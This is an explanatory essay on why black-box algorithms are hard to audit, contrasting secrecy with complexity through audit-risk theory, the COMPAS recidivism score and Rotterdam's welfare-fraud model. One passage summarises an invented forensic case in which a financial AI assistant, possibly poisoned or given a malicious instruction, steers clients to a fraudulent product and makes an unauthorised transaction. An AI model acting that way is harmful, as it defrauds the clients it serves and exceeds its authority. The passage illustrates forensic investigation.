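# Why black-box algorithms hide material risks from auditors, and how opacity differs from complexity

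## What an audit looks for, and what opacity and complexity mean

A black-box algorithm is a computer system in which an observer can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one becomes the other. Courts, welfare offices, lenders, hospitals and carmakers use such systems to score people, sort cases and steer vehicles. Auditors often check these systems using only the inputs and outputs.

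Opacity and complexity both make that work hard, and people often confuse them. A system is opaque to a given observer if that observer cannot know how it reaches its outputs, whatever the cause. Its complexity is how much it takes to describe exactly what it computes, which does not depend on the observer. A short rule locked in a drawer is opaque but not complex, so anyone who opens the drawer can understand it at once. A national tax code is complex, and remains hard to follow even though it is published.

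### Audits and material risk

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. Someone who did not build the system carries it out and reaches a conclusion backed by evidence. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the owner's specification. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives a similar definition and distinguishes external audits, which independent parties carry out, from internal audits by an organisation's own staff, whose results seldom reach outsiders. It also distinguishes auditability from transparency. An auditor can assess a system that nobody can explain, as long as records, logs and data exist to test it against a standard.

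Auditing is oldest in accounting, and accountants have thought hardest about what auditors can promise. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the purpose of an audit is to raise the confidence of the people who will use a company's accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are right in all material respects. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions that users make based on the accounts. It can be material because of its size or its nature, and several small misstatements can be material together. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Australia's standards board, the AUASB, kept this wording in its *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025).

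For algorithms too, a material risk is one large enough that knowing about it would change the decision of someone who relies on the audit. Suppose a hospital is buying a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the model gets one patient in a hundred wrong. The hospital may accept these errors if they fall at random, but it will not if they all fall on patients with the same heart condition. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reports only the rate leaves out the material fact, which is how the errors are distributed.

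### The three parts of audit risk

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. IFAC divides it into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before any checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent a material misstatement, or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement.

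The standard gives no formula beyond calling audit risk a function of these risks. Textbooks often write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%. The probability that a material misstatement reaches the audit is then 20%. To hold audit risk to 5%, the auditor needs procedures that miss no more than a quarter of such misstatements. If inherent risk were 100%, the procedures could miss no more than an eighth. Inherent and control risk belong to the company and exist before the audit begins. The auditor can lower only detection risk, by doing more or better work.

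For a learned system, inherent risk is the chance that training produces a material fault, and control risk is the chance that the developer's testing and monitoring fail to catch it. Detection risk is still the chance that the auditor misses it. Nobody can put reliable percentages on these risks for most algorithms, but separating them is useful because it shows which one a particular difficulty increases.

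Complexity first affects an audit by raising inherent risk. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, made this explicit in *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019). The Philippine accountancy regulator, the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy, reproduced the full text in its *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020), where paragraph 12(f) lists complexity among the inherent risk factors, along with subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and susceptibility to management bias or fraud. According to ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, all five factors were new in the 2019 revision.

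An appendix to the standard gives the example of a company calculating the rebates it is due from many suppliers, each on different commercial terms. The calculation is easy to get wrong because it depends on so many terms, even though nobody is concealing the contracts. The board also warns against judging complexity by size, since some small businesses are complex and some large ones are less so.

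The list of factors does not include secrecy. A financial audit assumes that management will hand over all the relevant information it has, answer further requests and allow unrestricted access to staff. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance and a qualified opinion would not be enough, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. Auditors of algorithms often cannot assume such cooperation. An owner who withholds the model does not make a fault more likely to exist, but does make the auditor more likely to miss it, so secrecy raises detection risk. Complexity raises both inherent risk and detection risk because it gives faults more places to arise and the auditor more to search.

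### How a learned system differs from a written program

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. If a line of code refuses a benefit after six months of unemployment, an auditor can check that line against the statute. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the United Kingdom, regards auditing such algorithms as familiar work because their basis is usually visible. It cites the model that determined A-level exam results in 2020 as an example. It finds machine learning harder to audit because much of the field's progress has come from models whose learned rules people struggle to understand or examine.

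Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out how training proceeds in a neural network, the commonest kind of large learned model. The developers first choose an architecture. This fixes a family of functions f_w that differ only in their weights w, the numbers that govern how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. They then assemble n examples, each pairing an input x with its correct label y, and choose a loss function L that measures how far a prediction falls from the label. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss:

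(1/n) × Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Finally, the developers test the trained model on a test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually deploy it, and if not, they change the settings and train again.

The developers supply a goal and examples, and training selects a function that fits them, so nobody writes down the rule the system will use to decide. An auditor could then inspect a long list of weights, but would find no line in it to compare with the specification.

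### Where opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, looked at mechanisms such as spam filters, card-fraud detection and credit scoring, and found three sources of opacity, or reasons an observer may fail to understand a system. Companies and public bodies keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but the person inspecting them lacks the technical skill to read them. Some can't be understood even by a skilled reader with full access, because of the scale and complexity at which machine learning works. Disclosure ends secrecy and an expert can make up for missing skill, but neither helps much with scale and complexity.

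Opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill therefore depends on who is examining the algorithm. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a philosophical study of how astronomers use opaque software, note that an algorithm can be opaque to some users and not to others, while opacity that arises from the complexity of the computation affects every user equally. A lack of skill matters for overseers as well as for the people a system scores. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI points out that an overseer who cannot evaluate a vendor's technical claims is likely to defer to them. An auditor without the right training is likely to defer too, whatever documents the vendor hands over.

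The same essay treats deliberate secrecy as the most consequential kind of opacity. Owners defend it by citing trade secrets, security, or the risk that people would game a system they understood. These reasons can be sincere, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that they can also hide self-serving behaviour by the decision-makers who give them. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another who cannot fully monitor it. If Cofone and Strandburg are right, secrecy can make faults more likely, contrary to the claim above that it leaves their likelihood unchanged, because an owner who expects no inspection has less reason to prevent them.

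Burrell's list is one of several. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) compares several such lists and finds that each includes slightly different sources. One of them includes the division of labour, in which many people each know part of a system and nobody knows the whole, but omits intentional concealment.

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas made a different distinction in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them, and nonintuitive when a person can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. For example, a lender's model might consist of one published rule, which is to refuse anyone who applied between two and four in the morning. Every applicant could follow that rule, but few could say what the hour has to do with repaying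 a loan.

An auditor cannot tell from a nonintuitive rule alone whether the pattern behind it is real and useful, an accident of the data, or a proxy for something the lender must not consider, such as a disability that disturbs sleep. Selbst and Barocas concluded that explanations of a model are not enough, and that outsiders also need a record of how and why its developers made it as they did.

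Stein and Raidl also distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which patterns in the world a trained model has encoded, and so not knowing the reasons for its predictions. Learning opacity means not understanding how the model's weights changed during training and why they ended up where they did. For instance, researchers have spent years studying "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. A network's designers can watch every weight at every step and still not understand such behaviour, so lack of access cannot fully explain the opacity.

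Stein and Raidl explain opacity by comparing training to the complex systems of natural science. A small difference in the random starting weights can grow into a large one, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the course of training is sensitive to the data. Because these features are part of how networks learn, removing them would change the method itself, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. The complexity they describe is a property of the training process, separate from how long a description the finished function needs. A developer who retrains a model from a different random start, or on slightly different data, may get a different function, and an auditor's findings about the old function do not automatically apply to the new one.

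### Secret or disclosed, simple or complex

Of the sources of opacity, secrecy is the one that people most often mistake for complexity. The two vary independently, as everyday examples show.

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | An insurer's unpublished points sheet with six questions | A bank's system for spotting card fraud |
| **Disclosed** | A bus company's printed fare table | A national tax code, or a language model whose weights anyone can download |

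The insurer's points sheet would no longer be opaque if it were published, because anyone who can add could follow it. If the bank published its fraud detector, outsiders would be in roughly the same position as the bank's own engineers, who can inspect the system but cannot follow it in full. Complexity also limits explanation, because a description short enough for a person to use must leave out more of a complex system than of a simple one.

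The table includes the tax code because complexity does not require machine learning. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can exceed what a person can hold in mind. They also show that a system's being disclosed and simple, the most favourable cell in the table, does not guarantee that it is fair. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment is short and public, but it may still discriminate against women who have been on maternity leave. To find out, an auditor has to look at the people the rule applies to as well as the rule itself.

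Some philosophers doubt that opacity matters this much. Doboszewski and Elder argue that people can establish that a method is reliable without understanding how it works, much as scientists came to trust microscopes. This view, called computational reliabilism, holds that a good record of correct outputs justifies believing the next one. They add that astronomers should trust opaque machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks on the results, and only within the range of conditions in which it has been shown to be reliable.

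An auditor can reasonably rely on a model's outputs when there are plenty of independent checks on them. Weather forecasts, for example, can be compared with the actual weather every day. Such checks may never be available for a model used to choose whom to investigate for fraud, because nobody learns the truth about the people it passed over. When checks are scarce, a good record may only mean that the errors went unnoticed.

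### What an auditor may see

How much an auditor can learn also depends on what the owner permits. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish three kinds of access:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- White-box access is permission to inspect a model's weights and internal computations.
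- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as its code, documentation and data and the developer's own test results.

An auditor may have one kind of access without another, such as the full development record but not the weights. The auditor would look in that record for the reasons that Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to write down.

Authors use these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and calls access "grey-box" when an investigator has a deployed system's logs and instructions but not its model. It uses an invented incident to show what difference access makes. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the training examples,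 corrupted a document that the assistant consults, or given it a malicious instruction. The cause could also be a model update or a weak safeguard on transactions.

The company that supplied the model can examine the training data for poisoned examples. The financial firm can trace the logs and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. An outside regulator with black-box access has to probe the system and perhaps build and study a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original's outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the regulator's conclusions to deserve materially less confidence. If the supplier has quietly updated the model since the incident, the regulator will also be examining a different system from the one that did the harm.

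Wider access removes secrecy and lets an auditor run tests that are impossible with outputs alone, but it does not make a complex system simple.

### Why a fault can pass every test

A black-box audit cannot detect a fault that leaves the test outputs unchanged, even if the owner is honest and the auditor is skilled. Let f be the system as built and g the system that its specification called for. If f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the test, any score computed from the outputs will be the same for both. To tell them apart, the auditor needs different inputs or another kind of evidence.

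Rare faults come close to this limit. Suppose a fault affects a share p of cases, and an auditor tests n cases at random and recognises every error. The chance of missing the fault is (1 − p)^n. If the fault affects one case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 cases will miss it about 90% of the time. To reduce that detection risk to 5%, the auditor needs about 30,000 cases. If the fault depends on a circumstance that never occurs in the test cases, p is zero for those cases, and testing more of the same kind will not reveal it.

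Such a fault appears when conditions differ from those tested. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence of robustness holds for the condition tested. An image classifier that copes with random speckle at a stated severity may still fail in fog. Evidence can also become outdated, because the data, the model and its surroundings can change after the audit.

A fault may also appear when the stakes are higher in use than in testing. The simplest test scores count every error equally, so a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose lower the score by the same amount. An auditor may see the overdose in the results and accept it as one of a tolerable few errors. If the system is then used to write prescriptions, the first clear evidence of the fault may be a downstream effect (a consequence of the system's outputs in the world), such as harm to a patient.

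## The COMPAS reoffending score: a secret model that need not be complex

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts and parole boards across the United States use its scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. The tool's owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since its development in 1998.

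COMPAS, often cited as a typical black box, seems to be opaque almost entirely because it is secret. Northpointe does not publish the calculation, and the evidence suggests that a person could follow it if the company did. COMPAS is therefore more like the insurer's unpublished points sheet than the bank's fraud detector.

### What the tool scores and what its owner withholds

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The full set has 137 questions, some of which are answered from criminal records. The software produces separate scores for the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. It calculates a raw score for each risk, then converts it to a scale of 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

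Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the raw violence score. In ordinary notation it is:

violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of non-compliance

Each w is a weight. The last three terms are subscales, which combine several answers into one number. The guide lists the questions behind each subscale but doesn't give the weights or explain how the answers are combined. In 2016 the company described the basics of its formula to the news organisation ProPublica, including that it uses education levels and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

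Northpointe maintains that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reply that "agency" does not include the person who receives the score. They cite *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required sentencing reports to warn that the company had invoked its proprietary rights to keep the weighting of factors secret. They also quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who observes that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. A corrections department may therefore have access to a formula that no one in the courtroom can see.

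### ProPublica's audit from outcomes

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* audited the tool in 2016 with less than black-box access. The reporters could not send inputs to the software and had only records of scores it had already given. A public records request gave them the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 with pretrial assessments. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years.

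The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. By its counts, about 65% of the predictions were right, while a forecast that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. The two kinds of error fell differently on Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
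|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Overall accuracy was about the same for both groups. The difference in errors is material to a court deciding whom to detain, and ProPublica found it without seeing the formula.

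Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) explains that the company relied on a different definition of fairness. One common alternative to ProPublica's test is to check whether a medium or high score means the same thing for both groups. The last row of the table shows that it nearly did.

No imperfect score can satisfy both tests when the groups have different rearrest rates. Let p be a group's rearrest rate, PPV the share of people with medium or high scores who go on to a new arrest, and FNR the share of rearrested people who had low scores. The share of people wrongly given a medium or high score, FPR, then follows by arithmetic:

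FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that, in both groups, 61% of defendants marked high risk were rearrested, and the score missed 37% of those who were rearrested. With Broward County's rearrest rates, the score would still wrongly mark as high risk about 43% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants who were not rearrested. Much of the gap would therefore remain under any formula with those properties, secret or public. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

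ProPublica's reporters could not tell from outcomes alone why the errors were distributed as they were, so they fitted a regression that predicted who would get a higher score. After controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, they estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The regression was a surrogate for COMPAS, and the main dispute became whether it resembled the original.

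### Two features and three rules

Much simpler methods predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which suggests that COMPAS does not depend on subtle patterns among its many questions. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that volunteers with little or no expertise in criminal justice were as accurate as COMPAS when they judged defendants in an online survey. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, was very nearly as accurate with two features, the defendant's age and number of prior convictions.

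A replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), gave similar figures. Lay people were right 64% of the time when they received immediate feedback on their answers and 62% of the time without it. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, was right 68% of the time.

Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had probably tested the two-feature model on the same sample they used to build it, which can inflate accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the result, because a model with so few numbers to adjust has little room to memorise its data. Equivant's request for tests on outside data is more reasonable, since a rule that works in one Florida county may fail elsewhere. The company also pointed out that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs, such as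 treatment, and that the risk score has only six inputs. The secret model therefore looks simpler than its critics had supposed.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University went further and looked for the best possible short list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a list for Broward County that predicts an arrest within two years for:

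- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute. On the Broward data, Rudin reports, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error.

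Her group does not recommend that courts adopt this list, and its faults are easy to see. For example, it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a single minor charge. A defence lawyer could object to this after reading three lines, but has no comparable way to challenge the COMPAS score.

These comparisons show that the task does not require a complex model. COMPAS may still be complex, because two models can be right equally often yet disagree about many individuals. Evidence about COMPAS itself has to come from its documentation, its scores and its owner.

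### Reconstructing the role of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to recover part of the formula from the published scores. In Northpointe's equation, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, and the other inputs can only raise it, so the lowest raw score at any age should belong to someone with no earlier arrest and the minimum on every subscale. If a researcher plots everyone's raw score against age, the lower edge of the points should show the contribution of age, even if most of the other inputs are hidden.

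Under the published equation, that edge would be a straight line, but it bent in the Broward data. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues fitted three connected straight segments to data from 100 people with no known criminal history. The raw score fell by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that. For the violence score, they fitted data from 92 people, and the score fell by 0.205 per year below the age of 22 and 0.025 per year above 48.

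The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse, so they had to assume that people with the lowest possible answers appeared at most ages. Their method depends on this assumption, which they could not fully check, and only the owner of COMPAS could confirm the result.

Northpointe's reply in 2020 came close to doing so. Its representatives called the equation an informal description for practitioners and wrote that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that the software transforms age before weighting it. They also reported that the company had described COMPAS as logistic regression with a small set of transformed features. If so, a trained auditor with the weights could calculate a score by hand.

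Even careful outsiders went wrong without knowing how the software defined its inputs. In 2018 Rudin, Wang and Coker concluded that the general score depended only weakly on criminal history. They had counted charges, and Northpointe then disclosed that the software counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear. The lack of a one-line definition, which the company could have published at any time, had affected one of their main findings.

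The dispute about race had a similar cause. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones, so a regression that handles age badly may attribute an effect of age to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker accused ProPublica of assuming a straight-line dependence on age. ProPublica's published table instead uses three age bands, under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. This avoids the straight-line assumption but treats a defendant of 26 like one of 44, so a weaker form of the objection still applies.

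After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin, Wang and Coker tested whether knowing a defendant's race helped to predict the rest of the general score. Including race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They inferred from this incomplete data that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. Their inference does not change the error rates ProPublica reported. Anyone with the formula could check directly which inputs it uses.

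By 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change. A patent can protect a company's income without secrecy, but how much an auditor would learn depends on whether the filing includes the model's weights. The company has continued to defend the tool, and CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists a 2024 statement from equivant titled "Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument". COMPAS also remained in wide use, and *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes it as one of the more prominent tools for sentencing and early-release decisions.

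### Mistakes on the form

A correct formula gives a wrong score if someone types in the wrong facts. Rudin illustrates the danger with a form of 130 inputs and a 1% chance of error in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole form is right is 0.99^130, or about 27%. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

This overstates the problem for the risk scores, because most of the questions do not affect them. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. With 26 inputs, the same calculation gives about a 23% chance of at least one error. For the three-rule list, which needs only age, sex and prior offences, the chance is about 3%. More inputs create more chances for error, whether or not the model is published.

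Secrecy makes the errors harder to find and correct. A defendant who spots a wrong answer on the form cannot tell whether it moved the score from 3 to 8 or made no difference. Glenn Rodríguez noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after he was denied parole. He could not show that it had affected his score, and the decision stood.

An auditor who has only past scores faces the same difficulty. A wrong score is still a whole number from 1 to 10, so it looks like any other. To check it, the auditor would have to correct the form and recalculate the score, which requires the formula or permission to run the software.

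The remaining option is to look for scores that seem implausible. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal histories and very low scores, including a man with convictions or charges for cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery who had received a 1. They argued that only wrong or missing data should produce such scores, since the documentation describes no way for good answers elsewhere to offset a long record. But they could not rule out other causes. ProPublica's data had errors too. Its reporters checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% matched a score to the wrong criminal record. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to tell whether an error is in the official form or in the auditor's own data.

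Publishing a simple formula does not prevent such mistakes. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, transparent scoring system. A court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. Disclosure lets people recalculate a score, but someone still has to do it before the decision takes effect.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin argues from cases like these that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Her argument depends on her finding that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful, structured features, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more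 by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

She argues that accurate simple models should be common because a finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This does not guarantee that a simple model exists in any particular case, so developers have to look for one.

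Simple models also help people use a score properly. The COMPAS risk scores ignore the current charge, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no prior crimes could receive a 1. Judges who know this can weigh the seriousness of the charge themselves, but those who don't may assume that the score already includes it, or may count it twice.

Rudin also thinks that owners have poor incentives. A company can charge for a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy, and if a score is wrong, the defendant bears the harm of extra years in prison. She adds that a very simple secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, so an owner who wants to keep it secret has a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires.

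She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would have put the burden on Northpointe to show that its 137 questions and secret weights predicted reoffending better than age and prior offences did.

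### Kroll's case against excuses

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll holds owners responsible in a different way. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because someone decided that it was fit for a purpose and must have had reasons. Those reasons can be examined, along with the design requirements and test results, even if the mechanism is hard to follow. Kroll attributes opacity to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects. He writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". He would call it malpractice for a controller to deploy a learned model without establishing that it suits the task.

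Rudin would therefore ask Northpointe for a model that a judge can read, while Kroll would care less about the mechanism than about whether it had been validated. He points out that aviation relies on complex systems with strong guarantees of safety. By his standard, reoffending scores had a poor record even before the ProPublica investigation. ProPublica's reporters cite a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 risk assessment methods used in the United States. The review found that most of the methods had been tested for validity in only one or two American studies, often carried out by the people who developed the method.

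Kroll's argument works well against an owner who knows how a system works but won't disclose it. It is less complete for the learning opacity that Stein and Raidl describe, which affects the designers too. Kroll accepts that learned models are hard to understand mechanically, but argues that their controllers can still experiment on them or decline to use them. This establishes who is responsible, but the auditor still has to find the fault.

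### Images, speech and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to tables of meaningful features, but many important systems use other kinds of data. A model receives a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values and a recording as a series of sound levels. A single pixel is not meaningful in the way that "three prior arrests" is. Nobody has produced a short list of rules that reads X-rays, transcribes speech or answers questions in ordinary language as well as a large neural network. Replacing the network with such a list would make the system easier to audit, but it would perform much worse.

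Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech. For these, she proposes networks whose reasoning people can partly follow. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, so an auditor can check whether it relied on the bird or on the branch. But a deep network still determines what counts as similar, and that computation is as hard to describe as before.

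Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her examples came mainly from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where tables of features are common. The evidence on COMPAS supports her, because publishing the model would remove most of the opacity and a simpler model would lose little or no accuracy. Auditors cannot assume the same of systems that read scans or write text.

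## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: what disclosure and simplicity did and did not reveal

Two Dutch cities used machine learning to help decide whose welfare claims to investigate. Rotterdam's model was complex, and the city eventually gave it to journalists. Amsterdam built a model that people could read, and the city let outsiders examine it before using it. Both cities then learned that inspection alone can miss a model's faults.

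These faults matter because an investigation can harm people even when it finds nothing. Officials can ask for bank statements and visit their homes, where investigators have searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. In Rotterdam, small errors have led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a fraud-risk model built with the consultancy Accenture, and the city took over development the following year. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

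Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model through public records requests. Rotterdam first released the code used to train it, a list of its inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. The city later handed over the model file when it faced possible court action, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED. None of the dozens of other cities the reporters contacted disclosed as much.

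Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of how each input's values were distributed. The charts came as a web page, and the reporters found rows of real data in the page's source code. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, stresses that the city disclosed these rows by accident. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and did not show which people had broken the rules.

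The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. During training, each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees and 315 inputs, and its training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. For a person with attributes x, it calculated:

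total = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T₅₀₀(x)

The software then converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Each tree had up to nine questions, so the whole model had up to 4,500. An auditor could read every question and still not know what any one attribute did, because its effect depended on the other answers. For example, a tree might separate men from women, then score the men on language skills and the women on whether they had children. Being male could therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

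Some faults were obvious once the documents were public. Fifty-four of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgements. In the field for general comments, the software recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Another input was a numerical code for the language a person spoke. About half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city did not know what it meant, so disclosure could not explain it.

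### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out what the trees did together, the reporters ran the model on altered copies of the training data. In one copy they made everyone a man, and in another they made everyone a woman, leaving the other attributes alone. They then scored each person in both copies. If f is the model and x_i is everything else about person i, the average effect of gender is:

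(1/n) × Σ [f(x_i, woman) − f(x_i, man)]

They also compared the scores of the actual men and women in the data. The two comparisons could differ considerably:

| | Comparing actual people | Changing only this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Parents' share of high scores, where 1 is proportionate | 1.7 | 1.09, with one child |
| Likelihood of a high score without passing the Dutch language requirement, relative to people who had passed | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |

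A high score here means one in the top tenth. Other differences between men and women partly hid the effect of gender, so an auditor who compared only actual people would have underestimated it. The same comparison would have overestimated the effect of having a child, which was small by itself. Most of the difference between parents and non-parents came from attributes that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

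These tests needed only black-box access to the model, but they also needed records of realistic people, which came from the accidental disclosure. The source code helped the researchers avoid impossible combinations, such as a parent with no children. They found more than 130 rules linking the inputs. Some of the altered records may still have described rare cases, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

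The reporters could not test every combination of the model's 315 inputs, since there would be about 10^95 even if each input had only two possible values. They therefore built a few profiles using attributes that had raised scores separately and interviews with people on benefits. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged by the model. These profiles showed how disadvantages could add up, but the reporters had chosen them to score highly. Untested combinations may have had worse effects.

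Age had the largest effect of any single input, and younger people scored higher. An auditor should distrust this pattern because the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. An auditor with only the model file could have found the age effect but not the shortage of young people in the training data.

The reporters could not determine whether the groups with higher scores had actually broken the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the investigation results. Those results might not have settled the question either, because the city had chosen people for investigation in several ways, including at random, after anonymous tips and by targeting particular groups. Suppose that 20% of both men and women have broken a rule. Investigators check 1,000 men at random and find 200 offenders, then check 1,000 women whom neighbours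 have reported and find 500. A model trained on these cases would learn that women are more than twice as likely to offend. Examining the model's decision trees would not reveal the mistake, because it comes from how the city chose people to investigate.

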